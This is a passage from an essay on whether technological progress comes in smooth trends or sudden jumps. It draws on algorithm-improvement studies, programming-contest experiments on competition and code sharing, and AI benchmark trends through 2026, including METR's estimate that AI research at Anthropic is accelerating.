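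The average family contained eight algorithms, but only 1.44 of them improved on the first one in this sense. Just under half of the families made little or no progress. Another 14% improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year, usually because researchers replaced a method whose number of operations grew exponentially with one whose number of operations grew as a power of the input size. Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent improvements" with the smooth progress of computer hardware.

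One family solves the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest total. For a list of a million numbers, the main methods need roughly this many operations:

| Method | Growth | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ulf Grenander's first method, 1977 | n³ | 10^18 |
| Grenander's improved method, within two years | n² | 10^12 |
| Michael Shamos's method, within two years | n log n | 20 million |
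| Jay Kadane's method, 1982 | n | 1 million |

Three steps cut the work by a factor of a trillion in five years. After that, the rate at which the work grows with the size of the input stopped improving, because any correct method has to read all the numbers.

Such steps are hard to measure in years ahead of trend. Grenander's second method was a million times faster than the first, but there was no earlier rate of improvement to compare it with. Families average only 1.44 improvements each, so this must be a common problem. The survey provides good evidence that algorithms progress in steps, but little evidence of how often those steps break an established trend.

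The result does not depend much on how the researchers drew the boundaries between families. In an earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson used 128 families and found 1.4 improvements per family, and 13% of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year.

### Did heavily studied problems improve more evenly?

Sherry and Thompson did not measure how many people worked on each problem. They mention lack of attention as one possible reason some families did not improve, along with mathematical limits and problems that remain intractable. Their sample also leaves out the most neglected problems, because every family had to appear in a textbook and at least one research paper.

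Many of the families that made no progress had already reached a mathematical limit. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the same collection in which 64% of the algorithms were already optimal in how their running time grows. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of optimal problems in that line of work at around half. On either figure, a long period without improvement is poor evidence of neglect. For example, Sherry and Thompson's collection includes 18 algorithms for sorting by comparison, but more research cannot reduce the growth rate below n log n, which merge sort already achieves.

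Some evidence suggests that progress is smoother on popular problems. In 2013 Grace surveyed chess, Go, physics simulations and two widely used kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The survey, as quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Grace cautioned that the data were noisy and that fast-improving areas were more likely to attract notice.

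The contrast with Sherry and Thompson's results may come from the measures used. A chess rating or a software speed test can register dozens of small refinements, whereas a growth rate stays the same when a program gets faster by a constant factor. Sherry and Thompson found that ignoring constant factors made little difference to total improvement in the 65% of algorithm families they could test. But they compared only the first and last algorithms, so they could have missed many small improvements in between.

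Algorithms can improve in enormous steps even on heavily studied problems. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every stop and returns to the start. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, even with methods tailored to that case. Li and colleagues report that an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantee a route at most 1.5 times the shortest possible length. The time needed to find a good route therefore fell enormously when researchers found the first fast approximate methods, while exact solutions remained very slow.

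The gains from approximation were usually either negligible or enormous. Li and colleagues found significant improvements for only about 20% of 118 problems, and few moderate improvements. The enormous gains mostly came from replacing exponential growth with polynomial growth in the input size. This suggests that step size depends heavily on the structure of the problem, regardless of how many people work on it.

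Memory use is closer to a neglected metric. Rome and colleagues found that only 14% of papers introducing new algorithms analysed how much memory the algorithms needed. In nearly 80% of 118 algorithm families, there had been no improvement in how memory needs grow with input size. If neglect usually left large gains to be found, many families should have improved dramatically once researchers looked. The comparison is not entirely fair, because memory needs in 84% of the families already grow no faster than the input, which leaves little room for progress.

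Rome and colleagues did, however, identify ten families whose memory needs still grow faster than the input, and they think these will probably improve once researchers focus on them. This is a rare case of someone naming neglected problems before any jump. If several of the ten improve greatly after modest work, that would be much better evidence for the neglect explanation than another list of past breakthroughs.

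## Programming contests and field experiments

Historical records rarely show how many people were trying to improve a metric, but the organisers of a programming contest know this almost exactly. All entrants try to improve the same published score, and the organisers keep every attempt, including the failures. They can also control how many rivals each entrant faces and whether entrants see one another's work. Contests therefore offer some of the best evidence on how competition affects the size of improvements.

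### Tweaks and leaps

From 1998 to 2012, the software company MathWorks ran week-long contests in its programming language, MATLAB. Each contest set an optimisation problem that nobody could solve perfectly in the time available, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A computer scored each program, mainly on how good its answers were and how fast it ran. The code then became public, and anyone could change a line and submit the result as their own. The prizes were trivial, such as a T-shirt, and people competed mostly for reputation.

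Ned Gulley's *In Praise of Tweaking* describes one of these contests, in which entrants had to work out the shape of a molecule from the distances between pairs of its atoms. They submitted 977 valid programs in a week, and 90 of these took the lead. For long stretches, each new leader improved only slightly on the last, often by changing a single line. Occasionally somebody found a much better algorithm and the score improved sharply. Other entrants then rushed to make small improvements to the new program.

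If the 977 programs had been independent draws, we would have expected only seven or eight records. The entrants set about twelve times as many, most likely because they could start from the best program so far and needed only a small improvement to beat it.

Gulley, who helped to run the contests, calls a minor change to somebody else's code a tweak and a completely new approach a leap. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, applied these terms to 47,967 entries in 19 contests. They measured how much code each entry shared with the program then in the lead:

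similarity = 2 × number of shared lines ÷ total number of lines in both programs

Two 100-line programs with 90 lines in common have a similarity of 0.9. An entry very similar to the leader is a tweak, and one that shares little code with it is a leap. This definition depends on how much of the code is new, not on the score, so it avoids the circularity of calling an entry a breakthrough because it brought a big gain. It can still misclassify entries. A copied program with all its variables renamed will look like a leap, while a brilliant one-line change counts as a tweak.

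| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Relative number among all entries | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Relative number among entries that took the lead | 16 | 1 |
| Average gain when successful | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |
| Standard deviation of those gains | 0.0022 | 0.0171 |

On a scale that makes different contests comparable, the average successful leap gained 11 times as much as the average successful tweak, but a tweak was five to eight times as likely to take the lead. Failed leaps also tended to score far below the leader.

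Miu and colleagues do not say how much of the total progress came from tweaks and how much from leaps, but their averages allow an estimate. Of every 17 successful entries, about 16 were tweaks, which together gained 0.0048, and one was a leap, which gained 0.0033. Tweaks therefore supplied about 59% of the progress and leaps about 41%. The averages are heavily rounded, so the share from tweaks could be anywhere from 54% to 64%. According to the published *Reviewers' comments*, an earlier version of the paper gave average gains of about 2 for a tweak and 24 for a leap, which would make the share from tweaks 57%.

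These proportions fit Christiano's view fairly well, since only about one record in 17 was a leap and tweaks supplied most of the gain. But leaps still supplied around two-fifths of it, in contests where over a hundred people were typically working on the same score and could read all the submitted code. The two categories also overlap in the size of their gains. Relative to their average, gains from successful tweaks varied even more than gains from leaps, so a few small changes to the code must have brought large improvements. Among entries that took the lead, new code was linked to bigger gains, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.15.

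Copying also made the entries more alike. Half had a similarity above 0.9 to the current leader, and the variety of code in use fell during each contest. Miu and colleagues warn that entrants may neglect a promising new approach because it can't immediately beat a program that dozens of people have refined. But *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, a later study of the same contests by Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), found that entrants who submitted only programs unlike the leader's hardly ever took the lead themselves. The most successful entrants sometimes copied closely and sometimes tried something very different.

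### More rivals, with no sharing

The MATLAB contests had both many entrants and open code, so they can't show which of the two made most of the steps small. Another set of contests varied the number of rivals while keeping everyone's work private until the programming ended.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examines short competitions on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete for prizes and ratings. TopCoder divided the entrants in each round into "rooms" of up to 20 people. Every room had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, and entrants competed mainly against others in their room. Room sizes varied, mostly between 15 and 20, because the entrants rarely divided evenly and some who signed up never appeared. These reasons had little to do with the problem or the skill of the other entrants. Boudreau and colleagues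 could therefore compare rooms working on the same problem, adjust for the entrants' skill ratings, and treat the remaining differences as an effect of the number of rivals.

Across 9,661 pairings of a contest room with a problem, each extra competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, compared with a mean of 283. Increasing a room from 15 competitors to 20 would therefore lower the average score by about 8%. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker incentives to exert effort, since each person in a larger room has a smaller chance of winning. They observed only scores, so the drop in effort is an inference, though a reasonable one because everyone had the same 75 minutes.

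The best score in the room hardly changed with more rivals. Each extra rival discourages everyone a little but also adds an independent attempt that may turn out unusually well. Which effect was stronger depended on the problem. TopCoder's designers label each problem with the fields of knowledge it draws on, and Boudreau and colleagues used the number of fields as a measure of how uncertain the route to a solution was.

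One contest problem that had a single label asked how many overlapping playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. It has a standard mathematical solution, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Another problem, about passing and shooting in basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it. One entrant wrote afterwards that almost everyone who solved it had done it differently.

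Each extra competitor lowered the room's best score by about 5.5 points on problems from a single field and raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined fields. The difference between these effects is better established than the small gain on combined problems, but the results fit the idea that more competitors help most when nobody knows which approach will work.

The winner's lead over everyone else matters more for the question of sharp breaks than the winner's score. Each extra competitor lowered the 90th percentile of scores by 9.4 points but the best score by only 0.9. Only one or two people finish above the 90th percentile in rooms of this size, so the winner's lead over the closest followers seems to have grown as rooms got larger. That lead should have shrunk if having more rivals were enough to fill in the intermediate versions.

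In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti examined 755 software contests with random assignment. They found that most entrants did worse when there were more competitors, while the most skilled did better. Both responses would increase the leader's advantage.

The scoring rules may explain part of the gap. A TopCoder program that fails its tests gets no points, however close it came, so correctness acts as a threshold, as range did for the transatlantic flights. In the MATLAB contests, a slightly worse answer lowered a program's score only slightly. The 90th percentile is also only a rough stand-in for the runner-up, because it comes from individual scores across all the rooms.

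### An experiment with open and closed work

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015), Boudreau and Lakhani report a field experiment in which they changed the sharing rule. They recruited 733 TopCoder members to spend two weeks on a problem from Harvard Medical School, writing programs to identify the gene segments that make up a large number of genetic sequences. Scores depended on accuracy and speed.

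Boudreau and Lakhani assigned the members at random to three groups of about 244, matched for skill. In the closed group, entrants could see one another's scores but not their code. In the open group, every submission became visible to the whole group immediately. The third group worked under the closed rule for a week and then under the open rule. These are the main results for the first two:

| | Closed group | Open group |
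|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 33 |
| Total submissions | 319 | 99 |
| Average hours worked, as reported by entrants | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 11 |

Sharing code discouraged people from taking part, and those who did take part submitted fewer programs and reported working fewer hours. Yet the open group produced a much better program from less than a third as many submissions. Nearly everyone in that group who submitted a program had studied other people's code, looking at 34 programs on average.

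The scores near the top are the most relevant to the argument about slightly worse versions. The 90th percentile was 24 points below the best score in the closed group but only 6 points below it in the open group, although fewer people were competing in the open group. Sharing brought other competitors' scores close to the leader's, which the larger number of active competitors in the closed group had not done. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of innovation policy, reports that scores in the open group rose smoothly over time and gathered near the maximum, while progress in the closed group was less stable.

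The evidence that sharing reduces variety is weaker than it appears from the total counts. Boudreau and Lakhani had experts check each program for ten basic techniques and counted every distinct combination as an approach. The closed group tried 27 approaches and the open group 19, but the closed group also had more people. The number of approaches per active entrant was nearly the same, at 0.59 in the closed group and 0.58 in the open one, and the open group had more variety per submission. Sharing reduced the total number of approaches, but much of the reduction may have come from discouraging people who would have tried something else, and less of it from copying.

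Another reason for caution is that Boudreau and Lakhani had only one group under each rule, because they wanted the groups to be large. A single brilliant entrant could have raised the best score in either group, and in the open group that person's code would also have raised the scores of everyone who copied it. The prizes also differed between the groups. In the closed group all the money went to the best programs, while in the open group half went to people whose earlier code had helped the winners. The lower participation could therefore reflect the change in prizes as well as the loss of secrecy. Boudreau and Lakhani report that the third group's results support the main comparison, but they warn against assuming that open work will generally produce better solutions at lower cost.

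In a summary, Innovation Growth Lab suggests that sharing unfinished work is more useful when people already know an effective solution, and that sharing only at the end may be better when they don't, because it encourages a wider range of attempts. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it used only one problem.

### Why rivalry and sharing have different effects

The contest results fit the expectation that having more people work on a problem smooths progress mainly when they can build on one another's partial results. An extra competitor adds another attempt, but sharing lets each attempt start from work that others have already done.

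Christiano's argument therefore seems to need the further condition that competitors can learn from one another's unfinished work. Otherwise, more competition may produce a better winner but not a closer runner-up. This could also help explain why studies that count competitors give such mixed results. Sood and colleagues counted competing technologies and M'Hamdi and Jeong counted manufacturers, but neither count measures how much the competitors knew about one another's designs.

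Forecasters can often check this condition before a jump by finding out whether rival groups publish working designs, whether employees move between them, and whether products are easy to take apart and copy. A field with two groups that publish everything might improve more smoothly than one with ten that publish nothing, although none of these contests tested such small numbers.

Rivalry also affects what people share. Miu (2017), in *Understanding Human Culture*, notes that some MATLAB entrants held back their best programs until the last moments of the contest so that nobody could copy them, which produced a burst of activity. An observer who knew the deadline and the copying rule could have predicted the burst without knowing anything about the programs. Patent filings, product launches and prize deadlines may produce similar bursts in public records of technology, since they give people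 a reason to reveal several improvements at once.

Competition can also make people publish sooner. A scientist who expects a rival to announce the same discovery next month has a reason to release unfinished work now, which would put more intermediate versions on record. How a field gives credit will therefore partly determine whether rivalry makes visible progress smoother or more sudden. People have a reason to reveal each improvement early if the field rewards whoever reveals something first, but they have a reason to wait if it rewards whoever is ahead on a fixed date and lets everyone else copy what has been revealed.

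Group size may have a different effect when people can share. In a separate experiment, Miu found that larger groups accumulated more improvement, but that smaller groups could make people less likely to all settle on similar solutions. A large open field may therefore improve one approach steadily but be less likely to find another. If that approach stops yielding improvements, the field could go a long time without progress and then advance sharply, though none of these studies measured how often this happens.

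### From two weeks to several decades

The contests described here lasted between 75 minutes and two weeks. That is long enough to compare the sizes of steps under different rules, but there is no earlier trend for measuring a jump in years of progress. A jump on the third day of a MATLAB contest might equal several days of progress at the previous rate, but that can't be converted into the decades used for the historical cases.

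The limits on performance differ as well. A TopCoder problem has a maximum score, so even a perfect solution cannot score a thousand times higher than a good one. MATLAB scores had more room to improve, and the best program scored on average 40 times better than the first. But the computer, the programming language and the task stayed the same, and Miu and colleagues point out that the rules prevented anyone from adding a new function. A contest to improve chemical explosives would have the same limitation if its rules excluded nuclear reactions. The leaps in these contests are more like a better bridge design than a new physical mechanism, so we can't infer from them whether competition would smooth the arrival of a new mechanism.

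Money and materials hardly matter in a programming contest either. Anyone can test a small change in minutes at almost no cost, so it is easy to try the intermediate versions. A shipbuilder can't test a slightly longer hull so quickly or cheaply. When each attempt is expensive and takes years, people will take fewer small steps even if every design is public. Contests probably overstate how smooth sharing would make progress in such industries.

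Contest entrants also know exactly what they are trying to improve. Contests are therefore a good model for metrics that people compete to improve, but a poor one for neglected metrics, such as the altitude record that Krupp's engineers broke by accident with their long-range gun. A reviewer of the MATLAB study objected that real-world success is usually more subjective and has several dimensions, and suggested that the results might apply only to special cases such as scientific progress. Miu and colleagues replied that they were interested in technological progress with clear measures, such as fuel efficiency.

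Some long-running projects come closer to testing sharing on a realistic scale. Boudreau and Lakhani describe the Human Genome Project, in which more than a thousand scientists worked for thirteen years and agreed to publish new genetic sequences within 24 hours. Its commercial rival, Celera, relied on patents and contracts. They also mention older industries, including blast furnaces and the steam engines that drained Cornish mines, in which inventors shared unfinished improvements with one another. A researcher could compare the performance records of such industries with those of industries that had similar numbers of firms but kept their designs secret. If sharing matters as much as the experiment suggests, the open industries should improve in smaller steps and have a narrower gap between the best design and the second best.

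## AI results as a recent test

AI research is a good field for testing the proposed causes of sharp breaks, although its metrics have problems. It has many rival groups, fairly well-documented spending, and metrics that range from obscure tests a few months old to scores that every large laboratory wants to top. Some forecasters also recorded their predictions before the results came in.

### Chess and image recognition

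The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of chess programs go back to 1984 and use the Elo scale, which estimates a player's strength from wins and losses. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no sudden jump up to 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The most notable jump was equal to about four years of progress, in 2008, though another AI Impacts page dates it to 2007 and gives a little over five years. Programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to beating the best humans, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

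Chess fits the idea that competition smooths progress, since many programmers wanted a higher rating and could study one another's games. But the association tests programs on ordinary computers, so its ratings leave out Deep Blue, the special-purpose IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself in 2017. The ratings therefore omit the times when a large company suddenly spent heavily on chess.

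AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is often described as the start of the modern AI boom. AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of trend, but had only two earlier contests to compare it with. The winners' error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet's was 15.3%. On a linear trend:

(25.8 − 15.3) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3.4 years

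A program that made no errors would have been only 9.75 years early by the same calculation, so no 2012 entry could have counted as a discontinuity on that scale. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm of the error rate, which has no lower limit. On that scale, these figures put AlexNet about five years early, but the earlier rate of progress still comes from a single pair of contests.

AlexNet was a large neural network trained on graphics chips, a method most of its competitors did not use. A similar network had won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011, which was a warning. The field was competitive and its results were public, but most entrants switched to this method only after AlexNet won.

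### AlphaGo and GPT-3

The dispute over AlphaGo is about whether DeepMind had a better method or just more resources. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's rise to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, while Yudkowsky stressed that no comparable team was trying to build one.

DeepMind's own tests isolate the effect of one part of its spending, the hardware AlphaGo used during games. On a single machine with eight graphics processors, the 2015 version of AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the best commercial program in the tests. Spreading AlphaGo over 176 graphics processors raised its rating to 3,140, so the extra hardware supplied about a fifth of its final lead over Crazy Stone. The rest came from the method and from the staff and computing that went into training it, which the tests didn't measure separately.

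Computer Go had few competitors, a sudden rise in spending and a new method all at once. An observer could have anticipated the method, because in late 2014 two groups published neural networks that predicted expert Go moves. It was much harder to predict that a company would put a full team on the problem.

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published curves that related a language model's error in predicting text to the computing power used to train it. GPT-3 followed in May. It was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, from the year before, and its prediction error stayed close to the curves. On this measure, the jump came from spending on computing power, and anyone who knew the budget could have forecast it.

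Text prediction improved on schedule, but the curves did not show when particular skills, such as arithmetic, would improve. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion adjustable parameters solved two-digit additions about half the time and three-digit ones less than 10% of the time. The full version, the next size up with 175 billion, solved all the two-digit additions and 80% of the three-digit ones. The commenters who argued over whether a jump in spending should count as technological were partly talking about different metrics.

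### Broad measures since 2024

Two organisations now publish measures that cover many models over several years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success on the curve is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

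*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives a doubling time of four months.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April 2026 it looked for breaks in this index, in METR's horizons and in two narrower measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the later data (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). For METR's measure, it used the logarithm of the horizon. For three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning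 models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

Reasoning models combined a new method with more computing. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, developers increased both the computing used for each answer and the amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Outsiders had little more than rumours about these models until OpenAI released the first one in September 2024.

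The one measure that showed no break was an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, the measures that laboratories were trying hardest to improve broke upwards, while the more neglected one continued as before. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the neglect explanation were right. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest break could have gone unnoticed.

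Part of the break in METR's series may come from its unit, human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024, which would have made steady improvement look fast. This can't explain the break in Epoch AI's combined index, which doesn't use human working time.

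The doubling time is otherwise fairly secure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since an error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

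### A doubled pace at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

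Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the published estimate to 1.4. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including most of what its staff found most informative.

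This change in growth rate produces almost no discontinuity. A year at 1.9 times the old pace leaves the metric only 0.9 years ahead of the old trend. To get ten years ahead within a year, Anthropic would have had to improve its models eleven times as fast as before.

The change came even though the field was about as contested as any in this history. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If the estimate is right, the cause resembles a sudden rise in effort, with AI systems supplying much of the new labour.

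In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to a factor of about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

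There are rival explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when nobody credited AI assistance, and that Anthropic's public models did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and perhaps large-scale training of reasoning models produced gains later at Anthropic.

Alternatively, a larger model may have caused much of the apparent acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, a new and larger family of Claude models, and found that the data also fit a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out, so the answer depends heavily on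 what a company lets outsiders see.

### When ten years is too long a yardstick

AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity suits trends that move slowly. AI metrics have been moving so fast that a ten-year lead would require an absurd advance:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Sudden gain needed to be ten years early |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity added worldwide | 2.5 times a year | about 9,500-fold |
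| METR's 50% time horizon | doubles every seven months | about 145,000-fold |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | about 15 points a year | about 150 points |

The first pace comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The third is 29 points a year (the current pace in dprkay's redrawn graph) divided by METR's 1.9.

A model with a 16-hour horizon would have to leap to tasks that take a person more than a thousand working years. METR couldn't reliably measure even a much smaller leap. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's set of tasks. By November, METR staff were describing AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

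A new record can look dramatic and still be only months ahead of the trend. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous best. Bogaart and colleagues called the jump notable and above the recent trend, but also "just one data point". If the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, five points would be four months of progress.

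Fast growth in spending also makes jumps harder to see, as Shah showed with a calculation about an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If the trend grows 2.5-fold a year, even a project with a hundred times the computing power the trend predicts would be only about five years ahead of it.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. It argues that no measure of AI has equal units, so a small increase in a test score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether the index points between 169 and 174 represent as much improvement as those between 130 and 135. This makes it hard to defend any claim that AI ability as a whole is smooth or abrupt. The objection doesn't affect claims about a stated metric, or dates such as the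 month in which a model first passed a particular test.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when it launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

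There was no earlier trend to break. The designers had chosen puzzles that existing models failed, so scores had to start near zero, and they cannot exceed 100%. Converting the scores to odds removes the upper limit, but going from 1% to 70.3% then multiplies the odds of success by more than 230, and a perfect score corresponds to infinite odds.

The gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the two setups came from the software around the model rather than the model itself. An analyst who plotted the 100% result alongside the scores from March would credit GPT-6.2 Astra with an improvement that was partly due to the people who adapted the test.

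The condition most clearly present is that the metric was new, so little work had gone into it before March. Several well-funded companies then had a reason to improve their scores, and two rival models ended up within nine points of each other on the standard setup. Scores had also risen quickly on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. That rise was a good reason to expect that ARC-AGI-3 would not stay hard for long.

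### The proofs of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled or helped settle several famous problems within about two months. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Later that month, it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, that month. Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem on December 2.

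These results count against neglect and low prior investment as general explanations, because mathematicians had worked on most of these problems for decades. The threshold account fits better, because an almost complete proof adds nothing to the list of solved problems, just as an aircraft that almost crossed the Atlantic added nothing to the speed record. Once a system can find a proof at all, it may find it very quickly. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found its proof on the third day of a run.

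The underlying ability also seems to have grown before it passed the minimum. An index of mathematical tests in Epoch AI's April study had been accelerating since reasoning models appeared. By early 2026, AI systems had also solved less famous open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Famous problems of very different ages were solved within weeks of one another, which suggests that a shared ability had reached the necessary level, though companies may also have decided at about the same time to spend heavily on such problems.

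A forecaster in 1914 knew how far an aircraft had to fly to cross the Atlantic, and could extend the distance record to that point. The AI results differ greatly in this respect, because nobody knew how able a system had to be to prove the Riemann hypothesis, or how long the proof would be. METR's scale could not provide an estimate, because it depends on how long people take to finish a task, and no one had solved these problems. An observer in the spring of 2026 could have expected AI to solve harder and harder problems, but could not have calculated which conjectures it would settle by December.

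The years-ahead measure breaks down almost completely for the local smoothing result, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled it in two dimensions by 1971 and in three in 2025. The highest dimension settled therefore rose from two to three in 54 years, then became infinite a year later.

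Partial results of this kind also show that a threshold can't be the whole explanation. A proof of the conjecture in four dimensions would have been a valuable intermediate step, but nobody published one. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof of it introduces a completely new construction. A new idea can settle every case at once, even if many people are working on the next case.

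### Gradual and abrupt readings

A gradualist can point out that the broad measures show no jump comparable to the nuclear bomb. Chess ratings, text prediction and task lengths mostly followed curves that people could extend, and the largest changes since 2024 were twofold or threefold shifts in pace. Ability outside well-specified tasks may be growing even more slowly. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If task lengths double every four months, those gaps equal about 20 and 21 months of progress.

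The opposing reading is that a smooth curve is not very reassuring when it is steep and getting steeper. Cotra argues that as models improve, they will speed up research further, which will improve the models faster. AI Impacts had considered this feedback loop years earlier. It said the loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, and that most feedback loops never move far or fast enough to dominate. It added that measurements suggesting very fast growth would strengthen the argument. METR has since supplied some of that evidence and, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Each step may still be gradual, but that is now a weaker reason to expect plenty of warning.

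People predicted the kind of acceleration much better than its timing. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems speeding up AI research, and METR's estimate implies that this has happened about five months sooner than in the scenario. Yet *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include people behind that scenario, called the acceleration "very unexpected". In August the group's most bullish member had given only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in a document it published about six weeks before METR's report.

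If Anthropic's pace increased because the company was late to benefit from training reasoning models, it should settle near the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause and Cotra is right that it compounds, the pace should keep rising through 2027. Public scores could distinguish between these explanations within about a year if Anthropic continues to release its best models.
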